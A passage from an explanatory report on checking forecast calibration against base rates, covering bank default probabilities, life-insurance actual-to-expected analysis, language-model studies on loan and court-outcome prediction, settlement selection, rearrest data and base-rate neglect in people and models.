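If defaults average 2% a year over the long run but reach 3% this year, a 2% forecast is too low for this year, while a 3% forecast repeated every year would overstate defaults by half. Neither forecast can be judged wrong until the bank says which rate it meant to predict. Casellina and colleagues point out that the probabilities banks report to regulators should reflect long-run averages, so a single year's default rate is a poor test of them.

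The meaning of a change in default rates also depends on how the bank assigns grades. As Heitfield explains in *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems*, a bank with point-in-time ratings moves borrowers to worse grades as a recession begins, so the default rate within each grade should stay fairly stable. A bank with through-the-cycle ratings mostly leaves borrowers' grades unchanged, so the default rate within each grade rises. A jump in one grade's defaults is therefore a warning sign under point-in-time ratings but may be normal under through-the-cycle ratings.

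One remedy is to test several years together, so that one exceptional year cannot decide the result. Casellina and colleagues compare a grade's second-highest yearly default rate with a limit. For a stated default probability of 1%, eight years of data and an asset correlation of 5%, the limit is 2.27%. But the method treats the years as independent. In their simulations with moderate persistence from year to year, it failed about 11% of correctly rated grades, roughly twice the intended share.

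Anyone prompting a language model should also specify which rate they want. A model without current economic data can at best give a long-run figure.

### Actual and expected deaths

Life insurers call their version of the observed-to-expected ratio *actual-to-expected analysis*, or A/E. They calculate expected deaths by multiplying the number of policyholders at each age by the death rate in a mortality table and adding up the results. They then divide the actual number of deaths by that total, so the choice of table can determine whether deaths look higher or lower than expected.

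Suppose 88 of 10,000 insured men aged 65 die within a year. The Social Security table's rate of 1.6% implies 160 deaths, while a table built from insurers' own records, with a hypothetical rate of 0.8%, implies 80. The ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E) is therefore 0.55 for the population table and 1.10 for the insured table. The 95% interval for the second ratio runs from 0.88 to 1.36, so the insured table may well be right. The population table's rate is far too high for these men, even though it is accurate for the population as a whole.

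Insured people differ from the general population because insurers choose them. An applicant for a large policy usually answers health questions and may have a medical examination, and the insurer rejects those with serious illnesses or charges them more. People who buy life insurance also tend to be better off and more often in work, and both are associated with longer life. The effect of the medical check fades as people who were healthy when they applied fall ill, so many mortality tables give separate rates for the first years of a policy. Annuities, which pay an income for life, attract people who expect to live long, and their buyers also die later than average, even without a medical examination.

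Insurers often calculate the ratio of actual to expected deaths (A/E) twice, once by number of policies and once by amount insured, because a few deaths among people with very large policies can cost more than many deaths among people with smaller ones. An insurer with few deaths in its records may blend its own death rate with the rate from an industry table, which is called credibility weighting.

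If an AI system gives a 65-year-old man a 1.6% risk of death, that estimate may be well calibrated for the general public but twice the actual risk for a man who has just passed an insurer's medical check.

### Language models on loan data

Studies of language models and loans have mostly measured how well the models rank borrowers by risk. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used records from LendingClub, an American online lender. The researchers asked three small open-weight models for the probability that each borrower would repay in full, without examples (a *zero-shot* test). The AUROC, a measure of ranking, was 0.67 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.61 for Qwen-2.5-7B. LightGBM, a standard method for tabular data, reached 0.73 after training on about 317,000 of the loans.

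These modest scores partly reflect the lender's own judgment, because the data included the letter grade LendingClub had given each loan. The researchers estimated that this grade influenced all three language models more than any of the other leading inputs. Averaging Gemma's predictions with LightGBM's gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

AlMarri and colleagues had both the written probabilities and the outcomes for 79,200 loans, ample data for checking calibration, but they reported only measures of ranking.

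Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 whether and when borrowers would repay 10,000 LendingClub loans. Lenders had written off 12.3% of these loans as losses ("charged off"). When prompted to answer as the borrower, the model predicted charge-offs for 1.7% of the loans, with an AUROC of 0.505, barely better than guessing. When prompted to answer as a credit expert, it predicted charge-offs for 36.1%, with an AUROC of 0.546.

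These are shares of yes-or-no answers, which need not match the risks a model would state, so the 1.7% alone does not show that GPT-3.5 underestimated the loans' risk. The 36.1% is harder to justify. A model should predict a charge-off only when it is more likely than not, so more than half of the loans it flags should be charged off. Since 12.3% of all loans were charged off, it should flag no more than 24.6% of them. GPT-3.5 still flagged 27.6% after Yang added the platform's overall charge-off rate to the prompt.

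GPT-3.5 did better only after Yang also gave it another model's predictions. With those and a more elaborate prompt, its AUROC reached 0.627, compared with 0.643 for XGBoost. Yang did not measure calibration either.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) combined several conventional machine-learning methods to predict default in a public set of 32,581 loan applications, and used a language model only to explain the results. The combined model ranked borrowers very well, with an AUROC of 0.954, but its calibration error was 0.117, more than twice the 0.05 limit they had set. They had trained it to give extra weight to defaults, which distorts probabilities, and did not recalibrate it afterwards.

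The explanations could also misstate the reasons for a risk estimate. In one case, the model gave an applicant a 94% risk of default, mainly because the loan was as large as the applicant's annual income. The language model's explanation omitted the size of the loan and cited the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business, all of which had lowered the calculated risk. One case cannot show how often this happens.

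So none of these three studies shows whether a language model's default probabilities match observed rates. The models they tested are also old and mostly small, so the rankings may understate what current systems can do.

The base rate needs checking as carefully as the model. About 20% of the loans in AlMarri and colleagues' data ended in a charge-off, compared with 12.3% in Yang's sample from the same lender. AlMarri and colleagues included five-year loans and loans dating back to 2007, while Yang used only three-year loans made from 2014 onwards. Both measured charge-offs over the life of the loan, so neither figure is comparable with a bank's one-year default rate.

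### Applicants who never get a loan

LendingClub's repayment records cover only the loans it made. A lender never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so a base rate from its records applies to approved borrowers, not to all applicants.

Suppose a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 21 of those borrowers default, a rate of 3%. If the lender had approved all 1,000, the default rate would have been between 2.1%, if none of the 300 rejected applicants defaulted, and 32.1%, if all of them did. The lender cannot narrow that range using its own records alone.

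Statisticians call attempts to fill the gap *reject inference*. One approach gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected ones, much as an auditor can weight untreated patients to estimate the risk without treatment. Both methods can go wrong when decisions depend on information missing from the records. A loan officer who approves one applicant with a poor credit record and refuses another may know something that isn't in the file, such as a job offer. The approved borrower is then safer than the refused applicant with the same file, and the weighting makes the refused group look too safe. A lender can also look up how rejected applicants repaid loans they obtained elsewhere, though those loans had different terms and some applicants obtained none. A lender gets the cleanest evidence by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but it has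 to pay for the extra defaults.

Rejecting applicants also hides cases in which a model overestimated the risk. A lender who approves a loan because the estimate was too low will record any default, but one who refuses a loan because the estimate was too high won't see that the applicant would have repaid. An audit of approved loans can therefore miss many of these overestimates. Life insurers are slightly better placed, because a researcher may find a rejected applicant's death in public records, whereas a refused loan has no repayment record.

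### What the rules require

Bank-capital rules come closest to requiring a calibration check. The Basel Framework requires banks that use their own default probabilities to compare them regularly with realised default rates in each grade and show that the realised rates fall within the expected range. The estimates must be long-run averages of one-year default rates. Basel standards bind banks only once a country adopts them. In the European Union, Article 185 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to make the comparison by grade and analyse the reasons for any deviation outside the expected range. The European Banking Authority's guidelines explain how to estimate the long-run average, and the European Central Bank has its own guide to the models. Banks must also publish some comparisons of predicted and observed default rates, so outsiders can do part of the check.

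American guidance is less strict. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators in April, replaced a framework from 2011. It describes *outcomes analysis*, comparing a model's outputs with what happened, as part of validation, and suggests adjusting or rebuilding a model that is repeatedly inaccurate. But it sets no enforceable standard, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI. A bank that used a chatbot to estimate default risk would therefore have to rely on its own controls. The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

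The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk when they are used to judge the creditworthiness of individuals, or to assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category does not cover loans to companies. Providers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare how they measured it, but the Act does not require calibration, so a provider could report an AUROC without checking the probabilities. An amending law postponed these obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The preamble to that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Because the categories depend on a system's intended purpose, they probably do not cover a general chatbot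 that a borrower asks about a loan.

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners' Valuation Manual, which governs life insurers' reserves, requires many insurers to base their mortality assumptions on their own experience when they have enough of it. The association's 2023 model bulletin on AI, which about half the states had adopted by 2025, calls for insurers to validate and retest AI systems and watch for drift, but sets no numerical standard for calibration. Colorado goes further on discrimination, with a 2021 law that requires insurers to test whether their algorithms and outside data treat protected groups unfairly.

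## What can be checked when the outcome is a legal one?

A bank finds out within a year whether a borrower has defaulted, but most legal disputes end without a court deciding who was right. About two-thirds of American civil cases settle, as Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), and judges dispose of many others on written motions. When a model gives someone a 60% chance of winning at trial, there is usually no verdict to check it against. Cases that reach trial can be a poor guide to the rest, because the parties choose which disputes to settle.

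### How settlement changes the win rate

George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the best-known account of this selection in 1984. Their model places every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct fell short of the legal standard. The plaintiff wins every case on one side of the standard and loses every case on the other. Neither party knows exactly where its case lies, so each estimates the position, with some error, and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning from that. They go to trial if no settlement would suit both of them, which happens when:

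plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > extra cost of a trial / amount at stake

Suppose $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost each side $10,000 more than settling. The right-hand side is then 20,000/100,000, or 20 percentage points.

In a close case, the plaintiff might estimate that the dispute falls exactly at the legal standard, which means a 50% chance of winning. The defendant estimates that it falls one standard deviation lower, which gives the plaintiff a 16% chance. The plaintiff expects to gain $40,000 from a trial after costs and will not settle for less. The defendant expects a trial to cost $26,000 and will not pay more than that to settle, so they go to court.

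Suppose the two sides differ by the same distance over a case that clearly favours the plaintiff. The plaintiff's estimate is three standard deviations above the standard and the defendant's is two, so they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 99.9% and 97.7%. The plaintiff will accept anything above $89,900 and the defendant will pay up to $107,700, so they settle. Because clear cases like this invented one settle more often, close cases make up a larger share of trials than of disputes.

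| Dispute | Number | Plaintiff would win | Tried | Plaintiff wins at trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favours defendant | 600 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Close | 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Clearly favours plaintiff | 200 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 (30%) | 96 | 44 (46%) |

A model that judged all 1,000 disputes accurately would give plaintiffs a 30% chance of winning on average. An auditor who compared that with the 46% win rate in the trial records would wrongly conclude that the model understated plaintiffs' chances by about a third.

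Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs' win rate at trial would approach 50% as the parties' estimates became more accurate, provided both sides had the same amount at stake. This prediction has less support, since nearly all the studies that Klerman and Lee review found a different rate. Joel Waldfogel's *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (1995) found rates very close to 50% where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, but rates varied widely where trials were more common. Because only 1% of cases reached trial, Priest and Klein had assumed that the other 99% settled, overlooking the cases that judges decide on motions.

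The broader claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has much stronger support, but tried cases can be either weaker or stronger for the side that brought them. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Where they found a medical error, 10% of claims went to trial, compared with 23% where they found none. If half of all claims involved an error, only 30% of the tried ones would. The opposite was true in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled and 37% in those that had. A third study, of injury and other contingent-fee cases in New York City, found little or no difference of this kind.

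An auditor cannot apply a standard correction for settlement, but can ask the model for the chance of winning if the case reaches a verdict, and test the answer only on cases that do. The result may not hold for other cases. Trial records are still informative, because settlement removes only some of the differences in strength between claims. In employment discrimination cases, for example, plaintiffs' win rate at trial fell during recessions, when people who could not find new work probably brought weaker claims.

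### Which legal rates exist

Four kinds of rate are common, and each leaves out cases or outcomes that may matter to the person asking.

| Rate | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals decided on the merits | Appeals that ended in other ways; partial reversals |
| Asylum granted | Grants as a share of grants and denials | Applications abandoned, withdrawn or closed without a decision |
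| Motions granted | Share of rulings on a type of motion that favour the party who filed it | Motions that a settlement overtook; whether the other side refiled and won |
| Rearrest | People whom police arrest again within a set period | Offences that led to no arrest; whether those arrested were guilty |

The reversal rate depends on which appeals are counted. The 11.5% rate for private civil cases covers only appeals that judges decided on the merits. U.S. Courts figures show that judges reversed 6.0% of all private civil appeals that ended in the year to September 2025. The 11.5% rate suits a question about an appeal that judges will decide on the merits, and the 6.0% rate suits a question about a newly filed one. Both rates understate appellants' success, because U.S. Courts counts a decision "reversed in part" as affirmed and a settlement can also favour the appellant.

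A reversal doesn't always mean that the lower court made a mistake. The District of Columbia Circuit reversed an extraordinary number of criminal cases that year, probably because of the January 2025 pardons of people convicted over the attack on the Capitol. In *United States of America v. Glenn Allen Brooks* (2025), for example, its judges set aside the judgment and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case as moot.

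The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Asylum Decisions* (2025) lists 26,545 asylum grants and 82,263 denials in the 2025 fiscal year. Grants made up 24.4% of those decisions but 9.9% of all 267,284 recorded outcomes. Most of the remaining applications were abandoned or closed without a ruling on asylum.

Such rates can also go out of date quickly. TRAC, a nonpartisan research project that analyses government records, put the asylum grant rate at 38.2% in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) put it at 5.5% by June 2026. A model still using the August 2024 rate in June 2026 would have overstated the average applicant's chances about sevenfold.

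Even within one court, the asylum grant rate varies widely between judges. In San Francisco, one judge granted 97.1% of applications over about six years and another granted 4.8%. Part of such a gap can come from differences in the judges' cases, including applicants' nationalities and the shares who are detained or have lawyers. A judge's past rate may also be a poor guide to the present. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout the 2021–2026 fiscal years, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average.

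Nobody publishes a comparable national rate for every kind of motion. Commercial legal-analytics companies calculate rates for particular judges and motions from court dockets, so an auditor has to check how they treat partial grants and motions that a judge never ruled on.

### How well lawyers forecast their own cases

Settlement is less of a problem when the forecast is about a result that any case can have. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers about a case they expected to go to trial within six to twelve months. Each lawyer named the minimum result that would count as a win and the probability of doing at least that well. The researchers phoned again after the case ended. If a lawyer's minimum was $50,000, getting that amount from either a jury or a settlement would count as a win, so the researchers could include the 59%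 of cases that settled.

The 481 lawyers gave themselves an average chance of 64% of reaching their goals, and 57% did, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.88. The errors were larger for low and high estimates. Lawyers who gave a chance of 45% or less averaged 27% but succeeded 48% of the time. Civil lawyers with high estimates averaged 81% but succeeded 63% of the time. The lawyers' probabilities contained some information about their cases but were far too extreme.

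| Lawyer for | Average stated probability | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 65% | 52% |
| Civil defendant | 65% | 63% |
| Prosecution | 73% | 67% |
| Criminal defendant | 50% | 44% |

Civil plaintiffs' lawyers account for about two-thirds of the overall excess. Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were as overconfident as those with less. Asking lawyers for reasons they might fail before they gave a probability did not reduce their overconfidence. The average probability they gave was 64.3% with or without this step.

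The follow-up calls also show why an auditor should record the goal in advance. When Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked lawyers whether they had reached their minimum goal, without reminding them what it was, 66% said yes. Those recollections would have made the lawyers seem slightly underconfident.

The sample leaves out many slow cases, because 331 of the 859 lawyers who took the first survey had trials that courts postponed until after the study ended. The lawyers could also influence the outcome, for example by accepting a low settlement that met a modest goal. A language model cannot do that, so a fair comparison would ask it for the chance that the lawyer would reach the goal, using only the documents available at the time.

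### Calibration of AI case predictions

In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The models read the facts of 200 cases and estimated the probability that the Court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. They also scored each paragraph from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation. Saka compared the models' overall probabilities with a simple average of the paragraph scores and with a "fusion" that combined the scores using several mathematical methods for handling uncertain evidence.

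| Method | ECE, Opus 4.8 | ECE, GPT-5.5 | Brier, Opus 4.8 | Brier, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall probability | 0.158 | 0.205 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| Average of paragraph scores | 0.160 | 0.125 | 0.205 | 0.212 |
| Fusion of paragraph scores | 0.457 | 0.463 | 0.451 | 0.453 |

Half the cases were violations, so always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The models' own probabilities scored better than that, and the fused ones scored far worse. Fusion did not improve the ranking either, as the AUROC went from 0.83 to 0.82 for Opus and from 0.85 to 0.78 for GPT-5.5.

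One part of the fusion misused Bayes' rule. It started from the share of violations in the Court's earlier cases, 89.8%, or odds of 8.8 to 1. It then turned each paragraph's score into a likelihood ratio by dividing the score's odds by 8.8. A neutral score of 50% has odds of 1, so its likelihood ratio was 0.11, and the formula treated it as strong evidence against a violation. In one case where the Court had found a violation, the nine paragraphs scored between 56% and 97% in favour of a violation, and the model's overall probability was 70%, but the formula gave 12%.

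Saka blames the mismatch between the 89.8% starting point and a sample in which only half the cases were violations. But starting from 50% would have created a different problem, because the formula treats nine paragraphs of one story as independent pieces of evidence. The same nine scores would have multiplied to odds of about five million to one.

The calibration of the models' own probabilities is harder to judge. With 200 cases, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.07, so the observed 0.16 and 0.21 probably reflect real errors. But Saka told the models to use the full range from 0 to 1 and avoid clustering around 0.5, which may have made their answers more extreme.

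The even split between outcomes in Saka's sample also affects which probabilities are right. In the full set of 1,000 test cases, 89.8% were violations. If 70% is the right probability for a case in the balanced sample, the right probability for the same case in the full set is about 95%, because the prior odds of a violation are 8.8 times as high. A model that is well calibrated on the Court's usual judgments would seem to overstate violations in Saka's sample. An applicant's chance of success is lower than 89.8%, because the Court rejects most applications without a judgment on the merits.

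Judges' votes can also be used as a check. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence with how judges of the same court had divided, and found limited agreement. A split vote can identify a hard case, but it doesn't give the probability of the outcome, so a 5–2 vote doesn't mean that the losing side had a 29% chance of winning.

### When the facts come from the judgment

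The facts in Saka's cases came from the judgments themselves. Whoever drafts the final version of a judgment usually knows the result, so the account of the facts may dwell on the state's failings if the court found a violation, or on what officials did properly if it found none. A model can use such clues to recognise an outcome that it could not have forecast. This is *leakage*, which means that the test material contains information that would not have been available at the time of a real prediction.

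One of Saka's results is consistent with leakage. A simple formula that used only word frequencies ranked the cases about as well as the language models, with an AUROC of 0.84. The wording of the judgments could explain this, but so could real differences between types of complaint. Saka also acknowledges that the models may have seen the judgments in training.

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) surveyed more than 150 papers on legal judgment prediction and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Deleting the verdict from a judgment is not enough, because the selection and wording of the facts can still reveal the outcome.

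An auditor needs documents written before the decision, in cases decided after the model's training data ends. In an American appeal, these could be the lower court's ruling and both sides' briefs. For the European Court, the auditor can use the summary it publishes when it notifies a government of a complaint. Testing a model on the same cases twice, once with the earlier summary and once with the facts from the later judgment, would show how much the judgment's wording helps it predict the outcome. A correction fitted to judgment text may fail in a pending case, because the model will have weaker evidence and its probabilities should be less extreme.

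### Rearrest and reoffending

Criminal courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant or prisoner will offend again. The usual registry for checking these scores records arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person. For example, if people in two equally sized districts reoffend equally often, but the police in one catch twice as many of them, arrest records will make reoffending look twice as common there.

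| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Share of reoffenders arrested | 50% | 25% |
| People rearrested | 200 | 100 |

A score that gives everyone in District A a 20% risk and everyone in District B a 10% risk matches the registry perfectly. But the true reoffending rate is 40% in both districts, so the score is too low in both and wrongly makes people in District A look twice as likely to reoffend as people in District B.

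Police arrest some groups more often than others for the same conduct. The American Civil Liberties Union reported in 2020 that Black Americans were 3.6 times as likely as white Americans to be arrested for possessing marijuana, although the two groups used it at similar rates. A risk score trained on those arrests could be well calibrated for rearrest and still misstate the difference in drug use between the two groups.

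Arrest records can also overstate offending, because police sometimes arrest innocent people. Conviction records exclude some arrests of innocent people but miss more crimes. Surveys that ask people about their own offences can reveal crimes unknown to the police, but they depend on honest answers. An auditor can compare several measures, or limit the audit to serious violence, where police usually have less discretion over whether to make an arrest. If only arrest records are available, the auditor should describe the model's answer as a probability of rearrest. This applies to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, because its best-known audits relied on records of new arrests and charges.

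Detention hides outcomes just as refusing a loan does. If judges detain the people with the highest scores, nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

### Can a group's rate apply to one defendant?

Even an accurate record of reoffending would leave open how likely the person in court is to reoffend. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) examined two instruments, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and Static-99, which place people in groups with known rates of reoffending. They argued that risk scores could not estimate an individual's risk with any reasonable certainty.

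Suppose 30 of 100 people with a certain score reoffended. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of 22% to 40% for the group's underlying rate. Hart, Michie and Cooke applied the same formula to an individual by setting the group size to one. In this example, the interval would widen to 2% to 90%, which would be almost no use to a judge.

Statisticians objected that this misuses the formula. Mossman and Sellke said so in a reply the same year, and Imrey and Dawid (2015) later found the argument "seriously mistaken in many particulars". Wilson's interval measures how precisely a sample of a given size estimates a rate. Setting the size to one while keeping the 30% implies that three-tenths of a person reoffended, which is impossible. It also means that no amount of evidence could narrow the interval, which would stay at 2% to 90% even if the 30% came from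 a million people. By the same method, if a coin landed heads in exactly half of a million tosses, its chance of heads on the next toss could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

A 30% probability that a defendant will reoffend already expresses the uncertainty about what that defendant will do. The interval of 22% to 40% expresses a separate uncertainty, about whether 30% is the right rate for people with that score. It is a mistake to read the interval as more uncertainty about the defendant's outcome, because that counts the same uncertainty twice.

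The replies do not show that 30% is the best estimate for a particular defendant. The defendant may differ from the 100 people in ways the score ignores, such as a serious illness that makes violence unlikely. The original group may also come from another country or decade. An expert witness can avoid claiming too much by telling the court that 30 of 100 people with this score reoffended within the stated period and describing who those people were.

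## Do models lack the base rates, or fail to use them?

Language models do both. They often give poor estimates when researchers ask them for population figures, and they tend to give too little or too much weight to a figure supplied in the prompt. An auditor who finds a wrong probability needs to know which fault caused it, because supplying the correct rate won't fix the error if the model ignores that rate.

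### Telling the causes apart

In Gigerenzer's screening example, 1% of women have breast cancer and a positive test multiplies the odds of cancer by ten, so the probability of cancer after a positive test is 9%. Suppose a model outputs 50%. It may use the wrong base rate, 9% instead of 1%. It may have the right rate but give it too little weight. Or it may treat the test as much stronger evidence than it is.

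Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, credits David Grether with a version of Bayes' rule, from 1980, that puts an adjustable weight on each part:

stated odds = (prior odds)ᵛ × (likelihood ratio)ʷ

Both weights are 1 in a correct answer. The table shows how models with different faults would respond to four questions.

| Fault | How common is the cancer? | Risk after a positive test | Same, with a 1% rate in the prompt | Same, with a 10% rate in the prompt |
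|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9% | 9% | 53% |
| Wrong rate | 9% | 50% | 9% | 53% |
| Rate underused (v = 0.5) | 1% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| Evidence overweighted (w = 2) | 1% | 50% | 50% | 92% |

All three faulty models answer 50%, so that answer alone doesn't show which fault a model has. Asking a model how common the cancer is shows whether it has the wrong rate. Changing the rate in the prompt distinguishes the other two faults. Going from 1% to 10% multiplies the prior odds by 11, and the stated odds should rise by the same factor. They do in the model that overweights the test, but in the model that underuses the rate they rise by a factor of only 3.3.

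A wrong rate may come from the training text. News stories and case reports favour dramatic cases, so a model may learn how often people write about a disease instead of how often people get it. An auditor can test for this by comparing the model's stated rates with the true rates for many diseases. If the model overstates the rates of much-discussed diseases more than those of equally common diseases that get little attention, the training text is the likely source.

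### Asking for the rate

A model may have memorised published rates, so a test of wider knowledge needs figures that nobody has published. Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) created 178 such statistics in *OPENESTIMATE* by combining conditions at random. One is the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The data came from a national health survey, the company database PitchBook and job adverts on Glassdoor. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

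The study compared each model's estimate with one based on five people, companies or jobs drawn at random from the relevant group. Most models were about as accurate as the five-sample estimates, and some were worse. o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-sample estimates for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the company statistics and 37% of the pay statistics. When the estimates used thirty samples instead, o4-mini was closer for only 38% of the health statistics and 9% of the pay statistics.

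Five samples are a low standard for a disease rate, because if 6% of a group have a disease, five random members will include no case about 73% of the time. But many of the 178 statistics are averages such as weight or salary, for which five samples are more informative. Adding o4-mini's estimate to the five samples still gave a better result than the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three fields. The models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy.

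*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from ten large American datasets on subjects such as income, health, drug use and arrests. Its motivating example is a 45-year-old non-smoking woman with a body mass index of 29 who asks for her baseline probability of having diabetes. Models performed poorly overall on the benchmark, and the paper concludes that current models lack the knowledge to answer her reliably.

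That conclusion may be too strong where it rests on yes-or-no answers. One of the benchmark's two formats asks questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The researchers take the probability of the "yes" token, or the share of yes answers over many repeats, as the model's estimate of the rate. This estimate may differ from the rate the model would state, so a model could score badly in this format and still give the correct percentage when asked for one.

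In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7 fill in a depression questionnaire for imaginary people from 120 demographic groups. Keough told the models to follow the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group and named federal data sources in the prompt. Scores run from 0 to 24, and American adults averaged 3.0 in surveys between 2005 and 2018. Across 28,800 responses, the simulated averages were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could check. Among the simulated patients, 18.2% reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

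A rise in depression since those surveys accounts for some of the gap. Adults averaged 4.0 in the 2021–2023 survey, although some of the increase may be because people answered more frankly when they entered their answers on a computer instead of telling an interviewer. Against that survey, the smallest excess for any group is 1.8 points instead of 2.8.

A surplus of dramatic cases does not easily explain these results, because Keough found no severe cases in 14,400 responses. Most scores fell within a single five-point band, as if nearly everyone had a moderate number of symptoms. The audit does not show whether the models lacked the correct averages. To find out, an auditor would have to ask each model for the average score as well. If a model answered "about 3" but its simulated adults averaged 7, it would have the correct average but fail to apply it.

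### What people write about

*Reporting bias* is linguists' term for the mismatch between how often events appear in text and how often they happen. *Shades of Zero* (2025) explains that people have more reason to mention unlikely events than ordinary ones, so unlikely events may be overrepresented in text. The paper also reports that models still gave improbable events lower probabilities than probable ones, so they overcome the bias to some extent.

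Researchers have looked for similar distortions in medicine by asking models to invent patients with a given condition. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* reports that 901 of GPT-4's 1,000 heart-failure patients were men, though about half of real patients are. GPT-4o did somewhat better but still over-represented men in 73% of the conditions tested. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 produced 36,000 patient descriptions whose racial mix differed from national statistics for all 18 conditions.

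These results show a skew but not its cause. A model that always chose the most typical patient would describe far too many men, even if it could state the correct share.

The effect of training text is also hard to distinguish from proper use of base rates. *MoBayes* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 performed much worse as a diagnostician on the rarest third of 49 diseases. The paper attributes this to common diseases appearing more often in medical text and so receiving too much probability. But a model that correctly allowed for how common each disease is would also favour the common ones.

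The effect of volume is easier to study when the text is in the prompt. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models positive and negative statements about two groups and had them choose between the groups. With equal numbers of statements, the models favoured the group with the higher positive rate in seven of eight tests. When one group had more statements but a lower positive rate, they favoured that group in seven of eight. The models could use proportions, but a larger volume of text often outweighed them. Text in a model's training data may not have the same effect.

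### Base-rate neglect in people

Psychologists studied the use of base rates long before language models existed. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short personality sketches and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. They told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The average answer was 50% in the first group and 55% in the second. The change in the pool multiplies the prior odds by 5.4, so a sketch rated at 50% by the first group should have been rated at 84% by the second.

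Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people judge whether someone is an engineer by how closely a sketch of the person resembles their idea of an engineer, and largely neglect the base rate. In a later demonstration, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. The probability that it was blue is 41%, but people most often answer 80%.

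Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that people seldom ignore base rates completely, and that how much they use them depends on how the problem presents them. He also noted that real base rates are often ambiguous or unreliable, so it can be sensible to give them less weight. Most demonstrations of base-rate neglect, as Shavit notes, involve very low base rates. When Stengård and colleagues tested a wider range in 2022, some participants almost ignored the base rate and others used it almost fully. Ward Edwards had found the opposite error in the 1960s, with people moving too little from the starting rate when they saw new evidence.

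Natural frequencies, such as 9 of the 98 women who test positive, help people because the counts already include the base rate. There is little evidence that they help models in the same way. *Do Chains-of-Thoughts of Large Language Models Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) describes one probability puzzle that two chatbots were told to solve using natural frequencies. ChatGPT solved it correctly with Bayes' rule, then again with 1,000 imaginary cases. Gemini converted one figure to a count, left the others as percentages, and reached the right conclusion by a wrong argument.

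### Signs of neglect in models

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a problem that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. A man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. Each model estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after being told that the man (or, in other trials, the woman) had performed surgery. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate from the model's own figures what its second estimate should have been.

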